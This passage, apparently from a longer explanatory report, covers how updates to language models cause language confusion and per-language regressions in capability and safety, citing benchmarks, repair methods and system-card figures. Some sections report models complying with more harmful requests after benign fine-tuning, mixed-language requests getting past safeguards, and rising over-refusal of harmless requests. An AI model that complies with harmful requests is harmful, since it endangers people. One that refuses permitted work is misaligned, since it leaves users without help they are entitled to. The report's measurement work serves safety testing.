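If none of the training examples are in Korean, the error that training tries to reduce doesn't include mistakes in Korean. An adjustment that slightly improves English and badly damages Korean then counts as progress. Researchers use the term "catastrophic forgetting" for the loss of an earlier skill during later training.

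Training can also change which language the model replies in without harming its Korean. Suppose that at the start of a reply to a Korean question, the best Korean token scores 2 and the English "Sure" scores 0, so the reply begins in Korean 88% of the time. Thousands of English examples then teach the model to start replies with "Sure". If this also raises the score of "Sure" by 3 after Korean questions, 73% of replies will begin in English, and most of those will continue in English. The model may still write good Korean when the user asks for it.

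Marchisio and colleagues found that models fine-tuned mainly on English instructions were especially prone to language confusion, and that fine-tuning in several languages partly corrected it.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

The Llama 2 and Llama 3 scores in the first section come from the same researchers' Language Confusion Benchmark. In one part, a user writes in a language such as Korean and should get a reply in Korean. In the other, an English prompt asks for a reply in a different language. Those Llama scores are line-level pass rates, which count the replies with every line in the right language. The benchmark's other main measure is

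word-level pass rate = (replies with no wrong line and no stray word) / (replies with no wrong line).

The word-level rate excludes replies that failed at the line level, so it can improve while the model gets worse. In this invented example, a developer tests a model on 200 Korean prompts before and after an update.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a line in the wrong language | 20 | 60 |
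| Other replies with a stray word | 9 | 2 |
| Line-level pass rate | 90% | 70% |
| Word-level pass rate | 95% | 98.6% |
| Replies with neither fault | 171 | 138 |

The word-level check is also limited to English words in replies that should be in a non-Latin script. It would miss 咖啡, the Chinese word for coffee, in a Korean sentence.

Zhang and colleagues, who work on removing stray text from Qwen's output, chose not to use the benchmark because they found that some of its prompts legitimately call for mixing languages and that its language detector sometimes makes mistakes. Instead, they had the model translate sentences into languages such as Arabic, Korean and Thai. They chose sentences whose human translations contained no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the model's translation was an error.

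Their results include two successive versions of DeepSeek's V3 model, which bear on the complaints about stray Chinese in V3.1. Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 0.14% of translations by the March 2025 version and 0.67% of those by V3.1. These rates fit about 2,800 translations per version, so roughly 4 would have been faulty before and 19 after, a larger rise than chance readily explains. Stray Latin letters also increased, from 0.57% to 1.06%. This is decent evidence that translation got worse, but it doesn't show whether the character 极 in program code was new.

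### Stray letters at each stage of training

Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot in several stages. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, tested models from different stages with questions that mix Korean and English. One set had Korean sentences with a few English nouns, and the other had English sentences with a few Korean nouns. The table shows the share of replies with letters from an unrelated script, such as Cyrillic or Thai.

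| Stage | OLMo, Korean questions (%) | OLMo, English questions (%) | Qwen, Korean questions (%) | Qwen, English questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| After training on example replies | 1.88 | 0.64 | – | – |
| After training on people's or models' preferences | 7.77 | 3.45 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| After rewards for answers that a program can check | 10.25 | 3.45 | 9.42 | 0.51 |

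In Korean, OLMo's faulty replies rose from 2 to 87 out of about 850. In one reply about Korea's Liberation Day, it wrote "colonialism" partly in Russian letters and partly in Korean ones. Qwen's faulty replies rose from 2 to 80 in Korean but only from 2 to 4 in English, so someone who looked only at the English questions would have missed the problem. The counts may be too low because they leave out Chinese characters, which Korean sometimes uses legitimately.

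The comparison is imperfect because the OLMo base model is version 3 while the later ones are version 3.1, and Qwen's last row is a separate reasoning model, QwQ. The figures also count faulty replies rather than faulty words, so longer replies would raise them. But the figures for Korean rise steeply in both model families and keep rising from stage to stage.

Rewarding a model for correct answers could encourage it to mix languages, because the reward doesn't depend on the language of its reasoning steps. Zhang and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, which mixed languages heavily during this kind of training. When DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, the model's performance got slightly worse.

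**Reply language.** Oh and colleagues found that after preference training, both model families answered questions that mixed Korean and English in Korean more often, including when native speakers expected English. The final training stage partly reversed this. GPT-5.1, which they tested only in its finished form, replied in English to just 24% of the English questions containing Korean nouns.

When the prompt named the language, all the models used it almost every time. They could therefore still write in English and Korean, and the fault was in how they chose between them. A user can often work around this by adding "reply in English", which would not help if the model had forgotten the language.

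**Gains and losses from a repair.** Oh and colleagues then trained OLMo on 1,079 pairs of replies to mixed English and Korean questions. Each pair had one reply in the expected language and one in the wrong language. The table shows how often the model chose the expected language before and after this training.

| Prompt | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English question with Korean nouns | 57.4 | 66.3 |
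| Korean question with English nouns | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Korean instruction about an English text | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| English instruction about a Korean text | 47.9 | 43.8 |
| English question with Chinese nouns | 32.5 | 49.1 |
| Chinese question with English nouns | 97.4 | 95.9 |

The largest gain was on English questions with Chinese nouns, although the training data had no Chinese. So an improvement learned from one pair of languages can carry over to another. Two of the six scores fell slightly, possibly by chance.

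Another repair reduced stray text in replies but caused a clearer regression in knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained two models to prefer clean replies over replies with stray text, using examples in several languages. On an exam in Arabic, Hebrew, Greek, Russian and Vietnamese, Qwen3-8B's accuracy then fell from 61.4% to 57.3% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 46.1% to 43.2%. They published only the average for the five languages, so it is unclear which languages accounted for the drop.

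### Blocking the wrong token

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, the Language Confusion Gate, does not change the model's weights. They designed it after examining what they call confusion points in Qwen3-8B's translations, the steps at which the tokens the software may draw include one in a different language from the previous token. A wrong-language token ranked first at 56.74% of these points, but a right-language token was among the top three at 99.29%.

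Always taking the top-scoring token only cut the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese from 4.5% to 4.2%. Warning the model about language confusion in the prompt had the same small effect.

Judging by the 99.29% figure, the model usually has a suitable word available but ranks it slightly too low. If it had forgotten the language altogether, it would often have no good candidate. A repair can therefore work at the last step, by removing the wrong candidates before the software draws a token.

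The gate is a small network that reads the model's hidden state and predicts which of four groups of tokens are acceptable next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, and everything else. If a token from an unacceptable group could be drawn, the software blocks that group. It never blocks symbols or the smaller scripts, and it always allows the script of the previous word.

To train the gate, the researchers needed examples of acceptable groups. They took them from the model's own top candidates, after dividing each token's score by the length of its list of numbers:

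adjusted score = (*h* · *e*ᵢ) / ‖*e*ᵢ‖.

This adjustment removes the advantage that English and Chinese tokens get from their longer lists. Stray Latin letters appeared in 12.1% of Qwen3-8B's translations without a gate, 6.2% with a gate trained on unadjusted scores, and 2.0% with a gate trained on adjusted scores. Stray Chinese and Japanese text fell from 4.5% to 0.1%. Translation quality stayed the same on a standard measure, and accuracy on the multilingual exam did not fall.

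The gate also blocks some foreign words that belong in the text. In translations where Latin letters could be appropriate, human translators used them 38% of the time. Qwen3-8B used them 46% of the time without the gate and 26% with it. The gate allowed an English word in 86.7% of the places where people had judged one natural.

In one of the researchers' examples, a Korean sentence about police officers entering a prison yard contains the English word "yard" instead of the Korean 마당. A gate can block "yard", but the sentence also has 타격 가스 ("strike gas") instead of the Korean for "tear gas". A script filter cannot catch that error because both 타격 and 가스 are written in Korean script. The gate also cannot keep English words out of a German reply, because both languages use the Latin alphabet.

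A developer would also have to check the gate after each update, because it is trained on one model's hidden states and may not work correctly on those of a retrained model.

### The Chinese feature inside Qwen

The gate acts on the result of the model's calculation. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) looks for the source of language switches earlier on. The team trained sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal state into a small number of recognisable parts, called features:

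*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *x* is the internal state, each *d* is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each *a* is that feature's current strength. To find the feature for Chinese, the team compared each feature's average strength in Chinese text with its average in other languages and looked for the largest difference.

In five models, the strength of the Chinese feature rose over several tokens before an unwanted switch into Chinese and peaked at the switch. This only shows that the two go together, so the team also intervened. Just before the switch, they subtracted some of the Chinese direction from the internal state:

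new *x* = *x* − *λd*.

Switches became less frequent, and a larger *λ* had a larger effect. Subtracting the direction for an unrelated language did almost nothing. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the switches, but it doesn't show what makes the feature rise.

This works because, ignoring a rescaling step, the subtraction lowers each token's score by *λ* times *d* · *e*ᵢ, so tokens that point in the Chinese direction lose the most. Suppose the Korean word for coffee scores 10 and the Chinese one 9, which gives the Chinese word a 27% chance. If the subtraction takes 0.3 from the Korean score and 2.7 from the Chinese one, that chance falls to about 3%. A top-p cut-off of 0.95 would then exclude the Chinese word.

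Subtracting a direction at every step is inconvenient, so the team built the idea into fine-tuning. Whenever the Chinese feature is stronger than usual in non-Chinese text, training adds a penalty equal to the excess. If the feature's normal strength in Korean text is −2 and it rises to 1, the penalty is 3. The team compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 210,000 examples.

| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning (% of replies) | With the penalty (% of replies) |
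|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Russian | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Russian | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The method worked least well on switches into Chinese in the larger model, which were also the most frequent. The table has no rates from before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning made the switches more common.

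The team's conclusion that the penalty preserves the models' abilities is slightly overstated. In tests of the version that discourages Chinese, with 110,000 examples, Qwen3-8B scored 2.1 points lower on general knowledge and 2.9 points lower on everyday reasoning than after ordinary fine-tuning, but 2.4 points higher on programming. The smaller model lost 2.1 points on a multilingual mathematics test.

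## Tests of safety behaviour across languages after an update

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. Refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behaviour, so further training can weaken them, just as such training can make a model answer a Korean question in English. In principle, an update could weaken refusals in Portuguese while leaving them intact in English.

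A safety test has to count two errors in each language:

harmful compliance rate = (harmful requests the model answers) / (all harmful requests)

over-refusal rate = (harmless requests the model refuses) / (all harmless requests).

Either rate can mislead by itself. A model that refuses everything never helps a bomb-maker, but it also refuses to tell a nurse how much paracetamol is dangerous. A model that can no longer write coherent Korean can also look safe, because garbled text helps no one.

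A safety regression is a rise in either rate after an update. Most of the research compares languages within a single model, so it can show a gap between languages but not a rise after an update.

### Ordinary training data in nine languages

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment. The researchers used an AI model to write 1,000 ordinary English examples of instructions and replies, checked that none concerned safety, and had them translated into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time. They then gave each fine-tuned model 440 harmful requests in English and the same requests in the language of its training data, and used another model to assess whether the replies complied.

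The fine-tuning method, LoRA, adds a small trained correction to the model, much like the one Thomas used to repair compressed models. The researchers could adjust the correction's strength, and set it to 8 in the main experiment. The table gives harmful compliance rates before and after training for the smallest model in each family.

| Model | Training language | English test (%) | Test in the training language (%) |
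|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
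| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

None of the training examples was harmful, yet Gemma's compliance with harmful requests in English more than doubled whichever of the three languages it was trained in. Llama hardly changed after English training, but Hindi training raised its compliance in English by 16 points and lowered it in Hindi. Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests after training, but this probably isn't an improvement, because it also complied with fewer harmless ones and may simply have become worse at answering anything.

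The larger Gemma 3 4B is the clearest case of damage that an English test would miss. Training in English barely changed its compliance with harmful requests in English, and training in other languages generally lowered it. But when the model was trained in another language, its compliance in that language rose sharply, and in Portuguese it quadrupled. A company that tuned this model on Portuguese examples and tested it only in English would have concluded that it was as safe as before, or slightly safer.

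Llama 3.2 3B showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its compliance in English rose after training in any of the languages, but its compliance in the training language rose for only about half of them.

Hawkins and colleagues often compare languages by the ratio of compliance after training to compliance before. By this measure, the change in the training language was larger than the change from English training in two-thirds of cases. Ratios exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because models usually complied less often in other languages before training. Gemma 3 1B's compliance rose 3.4-fold in Portuguese and 2.2-fold in English after training in each language, but the rises in percentage points (42.6 and 35.3) are much closer. Some of the rise may also reflect better language skills, if a model's compliance started low because it could not answer well in the language.

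The effect doesn't depend on unusually strong training. When the strength was cut from 8 to 2, Gemma 3 1B's compliance in Portuguese still rose from 17.7% to 42.5%. A smaller trial of models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using English and Hindi data, again gave mixed results. Compliance fell in the Qwen models, but Llama 3.1 8B became more compliant in English, especially after English training rather than Hindi training.

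The results for Irish and Tagalog are less reliable than the others. The researchers translated replies back into English for the judge. In a manual check, 74% of the translations from Irish and Tagalog were accurate, compared with 91–99% for the other languages. A native speaker also found errors of meaning in 17% of the Irish training examples they checked.

A general knowledge test would not have given reliable warning. Compliance rose with knowledge scores in some models, rose as they fell in others, and was largely unrelated to them in still others.

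**Looking inside the models.** Hawkins and colleagues also looked for a cause in the models' hidden states. They averaged the states after 44 harmful requests and after 44 harmless ones, and took the difference:

safety direction = (average state for harmful requests) − (average state for harmless requests).

They then measured how far fine-tuning moved this direction. In five of the six models, English training moved it furthest but often changed compliance least. In the two Llama models, the smallest movements came with the largest rises in compliance, while in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, small movements came with more refusals. The size of the internal change is therefore a poor warning sign. All 88 requests were in English, so this analysis can't explain what happened in Portuguese.

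The researchers tested each model only in English and in the language of its training data, so they also did not measure how training in English, a very common kind of update, affects refusals in Portuguese.

### When safety carries across languages

Damage to a model's safety in one language can spread to others, as Llama's English results after Hindi training show. Poppi and colleagues (2025), discussed by Hawkins and colleagues, studied attacks that use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards and suggested that safety properties may not depend on language. If so, harmful training examples in one language should weaken refusals in every language, and an English test would reveal the damage.

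Their view and the Gemma results may both be right. Harmful examples directly train a model not to refuse, whereas ordinary examples affect refusals only as a side effect, which could easily differ between languages.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports that Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) fine-tuned models on new or synthetic languages using only harmless data, and safety still got worse. The review raises the same concern about projects that adapt existing models to African languages.

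Safety training can also carry over to languages it did not include. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes training open models on a multilingual mix of refusals, harmless answers and general instructions. Safety improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in those it contained, so the models had not simply memorised refusals in particular languages.

This training often made models refuse more harmless requests. The increase was slight in Apertus, an open multilingual model, but substantial in OLMo, which had refused very few before. A further round of training, on pairs of better and worse replies, reduced these refusals without making attacks much more successful. The safety training also made the models somewhat less capable, mostly in mathematics.

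Safety training in English can also reduce the quality of a model's writing in other languages. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) reports that Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) trained models in English to produce less biased and toxic text. The benefit partly carried over to other languages, but the quality of the writing in those languages often fell, which safety scores would not show.

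Developers can try to remove risky examples before training. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) notes that earlier methods for finding such examples mostly ignored differences between languages and relied on a single layer of the model. It argues that the relevant signals are spread over several layers.

### Safety by language in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results. Several of Anthropic's cards give safety results by language for successive commercial models on the same test, which is rare. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic added five languages to the English test by translating the same requests into each. It added Hindi for Opus 4.6.

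The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its successor, Sonnet 4.6, using figures that Anthropic published together in February 2026. The harmful compliance rate here is 100% minus Anthropic's "harmless response rate".

| Language | Harmful compliance, Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 (%) | Over-refusal, Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.42 → 0.61 | 0.04 → 0.21 |
| French | 1.59 → 0.72 | 0.09 → 0.24 |
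| Russian | 2.02 → 0.90 | 0.05 → 0.25 |
| Chinese | 2.73 → 0.71 | 0.13 → 0.34 |
| Korean | 2.98 → 0.69 | 0.07 → 0.43 |
| Arabic | 1.87 → 0.50 | 0.06 → 0.45 |
| Hindi | 2.13 → 0.20 | 0.13 → 0.94 |

Sonnet 4.6 answered fewer harmful requests in every language and refused more harmless ones. Its refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 0.17 percentage points in English, to about one in 476, and by 0.81 percentage points in Hindi, to about one in 106.

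Anthropic did not report error margins for each language, but they can be estimated from the 0.05-point margin it gave for Sonnet 4.6's average over all seven languages. One language has about a seventh of the data, which implies a margin of 0.1 to 0.2 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the regression in Hindi, which was larger than in English, though the model still answered more than 99% of harmless Hindi requests.

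Anthropic also ran a harder test in which harmless requests came with long justifications or academic framing. Over-refusal fell from 8.50% with Sonnet 4.5 to 0.18% with Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic ran this test only in English, so the card doesn't show whether Hindi speakers got the same improvement.

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, by contrast, the over-refusal rate rose from 0.22% to 0.37% in English but fell in the other six languages, and the average over all languages fell. In Hindi it fell from 1.49% to 1.06%, and in Arabic from 1.35% to 1.09%. A test in English alone would have shown a regression and missed these improvements.

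Scores from different system cards are often not comparable, even for the same model. In the Opus 4.5 card, that model's over-refusal rate in Arabic is 0.32%. Anthropic then added new requests to the test, and in the Opus 4.6 card the rate for Opus 4.5 is 1.35%. Opus 4.6 scored 1.09% on this newer test, so the Arabic rate fell from one model to the next. Comparing the figures from each model's own card would wrongly suggest that it had more than tripled, from 0.32% to 1.09%.

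A new judge can have a similar effect. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic replaced the judge, the model that grades the replies, with a newer one that catches more moderate violations. Sonnet 4.6's harmful compliance rate is 0.62% in its own card and 1.82% in the Opus 4.8 card, although Sonnet 4.6 had not changed. Anthropic had also updated the test in other ways, so the new judge may not account for the whole difference.

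The later cards for Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic's *System Card*, released in September 2026) give only averages over the seven languages for these tests. Without extra instructions from Anthropic's own app, Fable 5.1 complied with 5.33% of harmful requests, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5. With those instructions, the rates were 0.47% for Fable 5.1 and 0.46% for Fable 5.

Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and another recent model, Opus 5, to questions about illegal drugs, but does not break the gap down by language. If each language has the same number of requests, the 2.27-point rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could mean a rise of 2.27 points in every language, or almost 16 points in one language and no change in the others.

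Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that recent models score close to perfect on its basic tests, but that the tests still helped to identify clear regressions. That is a good reason to keep publishing the results by language.

### The joint testing exercise and the standing gap

There is much more evidence that models are less safe in some languages than in others. *All Languages Matter* (2023), an early comparison of four widely used models, found that they were more likely to give unsafe replies to non-English requests. In one example, a model gave a safe reply in English and an unsafe one in Chinese. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) lists several later tests that also found weaker safeguards outside English, including MultiJail, which has 3,150 requests in ten languages. The 2026 paper argues that some failures come from particular requests in particular languages,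 so a language's difficulty or a model's weakness in it can't explain them all.

Mixing languages can weaken safeguards further. The review of low-resource languages cites a 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues in which mixed-language requests got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 up to 67% of the time and those of GPT-4 up to 40%, though both models are now old. The review also notes that many Africans mix languages in everyday conversation, with no intention of getting past safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, also warns of weaker safeguards in mixed and less widely resourced languages.

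Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint government exercise to test the problem, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea.

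*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a report by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The tests used more than 6,000 translated requests about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the automated judge, which the participants checked against human raters.

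Slides from Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, list three lessons from a multilingual testing exercise: grading is inherently subjective, translation is imperfect, and automated scoring has limits. These problems are less serious when testing for a regression. A clumsy Telugu translation makes it hard to compare results in Telugu and English, but the old and new versions of a model can be tested on the same translation. The exercise tested only one version of each model, so it provides no evidence of a regression.

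Safety research has concentrated on English. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* cites a survey of nearly 300 publications by Yong and colleagues (2025), which found that even widely used languages other than English received very little attention and that the gap was growing. Another survey, cited in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), found that 113 of 144 safety datasets, or 78.5%, were entirely in English. A developer who wants to compare two versions of a model in Telugu may therefore have to build the test first.

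### Filters outside the main model

Many products do not rely on the model's refusals alone. A separate filter, usually a smaller model, reads the user's request, the reply or both, and blocks anything it classes as unsafe. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test that compares a new filter with 11 existing ones, measures their errors with two rates:

recall = (harmful items the filter flags) / (all harmful items)

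false-positive rate = (harmless items the filter flags) / (all harmless items).

A filter can become less effective in one language because the main model has changed. Suppose the main model answers 2% of harmful requests in both English and Korean, and the filter catches 90% of those answers. Users then receive harmful answers to 2% × 10% = 0.2% of harmful requests.

An update changes the main model's Korean, perhaps by making it less direct or mixing in English words. The model's compliance rate is still 2% and the filter is unchanged, but the filter was trained mostly on English and catches only 60% of the new harmful Korean answers. Korean users therefore receive harmful answers to 2% × 40% = 0.8% of requests, four times as many as before.

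That example is hypothetical. Public filter tests can show whether a filter works in several languages to begin with. They mostly use fixed collections of text, so they can't measure how the filter performs when the main model changes its wording.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a safety filter and warns that such filters can score well in English but much worse in other languages. A filter may understand those languages well but not have been trained to separate safe from unsafe text in them. The paper checks for this using PolyGuardPrompts, a set of about 29,000 pairs of requests and replies in 17 languages.

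They note that PolyGuardPrompts and their own multilingual data are both based on translated English text. A filter could do well on translations and still miss slang or euphemisms used only in Korean. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* similarly argues that a filter for Taiwanese Mandarin needs local cultural knowledge from its original training and can't get it from translated safety examples alone.

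Some filters are designed to rely on skills carrying over between languages. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups of similar ones and trains a filter on 13 widely used languages drawn from those groups. This takes far fewer resources than training on all 100, but the filter's performance in the other 87 depends entirely on how well its training carries over. Anyone who retrains such a filter would need to test it again in those languages too.

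Developers' tests of the main model may not cover the filter. Anthropic measured Fable 5.1's responses to harmful and harmless requests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so even a breakdown by language would not have revealed a filter that failed in Hindi.

A filter's multilingual score may also measure something other than how well it filters. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes models that classify text according to a written policy. OpenAI tested them in 14 languages with a translated exam of general knowledge, and they did as well as the ordinary models they were based on. As OpenAI acknowledges, this does not directly assess how well they classify content, so a model could do well on the exam in Korean and still fail to recognise a threat in that language.

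## Test scores by language and what averages hide

The translated exam in OpenAI's report on its safety filters is also the main source of public scores by language. It is based on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of about 14,000 English questions on academic and professional subjects, each with four answer choices. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results on translations of MMLU for several models, but readers can only sometimes use these tables to check whether a new version got worse in a language such as Bengali or German.

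### How a language disappears in an average

Developers often sum up a test in one aggregate score. When an update affects each language differently,

change in aggregate = sum over all languages of (share of the prompts × change in pass rate).

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 are in English and 200 in Thai. The Thai pass rate falls from 80% to 60%, and the English pass rate rises by half a percentage point.

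| Language | Share of prompts (%) | Change in pass rate (points) | Effect on aggregate (points) | Change in passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | +0.5 | +0.45 | +45 |
| Thai | 2 | −20 | −0.40 | −40 |
| All others | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | – | +0.05 | +5 |

Thai has lost a quarter of its passes, 40 of 160, while the aggregate has gone up. A rule that blocks any release whose aggregate falls by more than half a point would allow a 25-point drop in Thai even if English gained nothing.

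The developer in this example already has enough data to see the fall in Thai by reporting that language separately. With 200 Thai prompts per version, chance can move the result by about 9 points, so a 20-point fall would be clear. With only 20 prompts, chance could move it by about 28 points, so the same fall could be luck.

Even an average that gives every language equal weight can hide a collapse in one of them. The same drop in Thai scores lowers an average of 15 languages by 1.3 points and an average of 91 languages by 0.2.

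### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two reasoning models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, on the same professionally translated exam in 14 languages. It skips GPT-5.1, the version in between. The last column here converts the change in score into a number of questions, assuming that OpenAI used all 14,000 or so.

| Language | GPT-5 (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) | Net change in correct answers |
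|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 90.9 | 90.4 | −70 |
| Bengali | 89.2 | 88.9 | −42 |
| Arabic | 90.3 | 90.1 | −28 |
| Yoruba | 80.6 | 80.8 | +28 |
| Spanish | 91.0 | 91.3 | +42 |
| German | 89.6 | 90.3 | +98 |
| Average of 14 languages | 89.4 | 89.4 | 0 |

Scores fell in seven languages, including French, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, rose in five and stayed the same in two. OpenAI described the new model as "generally on par" with the old one, which is fair. The average didn't change, but it also wouldn't have changed if Indonesian had lost ten points and German had gained ten.

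Is the Indonesian loss of 70 answers a regression or luck? That depends on a figure OpenAI did not publish, the number of answers that changed in either direction. Let *b* be the number of answers that the update broke and *c* the number that it fixed. If the update made no real difference, each changed answer is like a coin toss. McNemar's test, a standard method for such before-and-after data, relies on this. For large numbers it amounts to

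*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*),

and chance rarely produces a *z* above 2 or below −2. If 500 Indonesian answers changed, 285 for the worse and 215 for the better, *z* is 3.1 and the regression is probably real. If 1,500 changed, 785 for the worse and 715 for the better, *z* is 1.8 and the loss could be luck. Testing many languages makes false alarms more likely too. With 14 independent comparisons, there is about an even chance that at least one crosses the usual threshold although nothing has changed.

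OpenAI has since applied McNemar's test to safety scores. In its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the score for handling requests for sexual content fell by a statistically significant 5.1 points from the previous model. The score for hateful content fell further, by 7.7 points, but that drop was not significant. Judging a drop therefore requires knowing how many prompts were tested and how many results changed, as well as its size. A table of scores by language could also mark which changes are significant, with little extra work.

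The GPT-5.2 table also has no row for English. It therefore can't show whether English held steady while Indonesian slipped.

Comparisons with older models are less reliable because OpenAI changed how it read the answers. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a German score of 90.5% for o3, an earlier reasoning model. GPT-5 scored 89.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 90.3%, which looks like a regression followed by a recovery. But for o3, a program stripped out the formatting and searched for translations of the word "Answer", while for the later models another model picked out the chosen option. A correct reply in an unexpected form could fail under the old method and pass under the new one, and the 0.9-point difference between o3 and GPT-5 is only about 126 replies.

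The gpt-oss card includes test scores for different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that companies can change without changing the model's weights. Users can run gpt-oss-120b at low, medium or high effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Going from high to low effort reduced scores by 4.4 points in German (83.0% to 78.6%), 7.7 in Korean and 9.4 in Bengali (80.9% to 71.5%). A company that made this change to save money would see scores fall more than twice as much in Bengali as in German.

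### Claude's scores relative to English

Anthropic publishes its scores in a different form:

relative score = 100 × (accuracy in the language) / (accuracy in English).

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* once listed test scores for Claude Sonnet 3.7 beside those for its successor, Sonnet 4. Anthropic later added scores for Sonnet 4.5 on the same human-translated questions.

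| Language | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.2 |
| German | 96.2 | 94.7 | 97.0 |
| Korean | 95.2 | 95.9 | 96.7 |
| Hindi | 94.2 | 95.8 | 96.7 |
| Bengali | 92.4 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Swahili | 89.2 | 87.1 | 91.1 |
| Yoruba | 76.7 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| Average of 14 languages | 93.9 | 94.1 | 95.4 |

The average score rose slightly from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, but the Swahili score fell by 2.1 and the German score by 1.5. Scores in four other languages fell by 0.3 or less, which is too little to be meaningful. Anthropic gave no margins of error, but if it used the whole exam, chance would not easily explain the drops in Swahili and German.

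A language's score relative to English can fall because English improved. German's relative score fell from 96.2% to 94.7%, but its accuracy could have stayed the same if English accuracy rose by 1.6% (96.2 / 94.7 = 1.016). Dividing one language's relative score by another's cancels out the English score. By this measure, German went from 98.6% of the Spanish score to 97.1%. Either German got worse, or it stayed the same while Spanish and most other languages improved, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which happened.

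By Sonnet 4.5, both languages were above their old level. In the larger Opus model, by contrast, every language rose relative to English from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. It is unclear whether Anthropic noticed the German result and repaired it, or the next round of training happened to help.

Scores in the current version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* can't be compared directly with earlier ones, because it uses a different test, Global-MMLU, which extends MMLU to 42 languages. In Yoruba, Sonnet 4.5 scored 79.7 on the old test and Sonnet 5.5 scored 93.6 on the new one. Much of that difference may be real improvement, but measuring how much would require running one of the models on both tests.

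Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the new table, scores between 98.5 and 99.8 in all 14 languages. Anthropic left out questions that a safety filter blocked or that the model did not answer. These made up as much as 1.7% of the questions for a single score, which is more than the 1.3-point gap between Fable 5.2's highest and lowest scores. Because unanswered questions are left out, an update that made the model fail to answer some Yoruba questions would not lower its score for those failures.

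The differences are much larger between models of different sizes. Fable 5.2 scores 99.8 in Spanish and 98.5 in Yoruba, while Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scores 98.1 and 87.0. Replacing Fable 5.2 with Haiku 5.5 in a product would lower the scores by 1.7 points in Spanish and 11.5 in Yoruba, on top of any drop in English. Customers might know only that the price had fallen.

### Where the published figures stop

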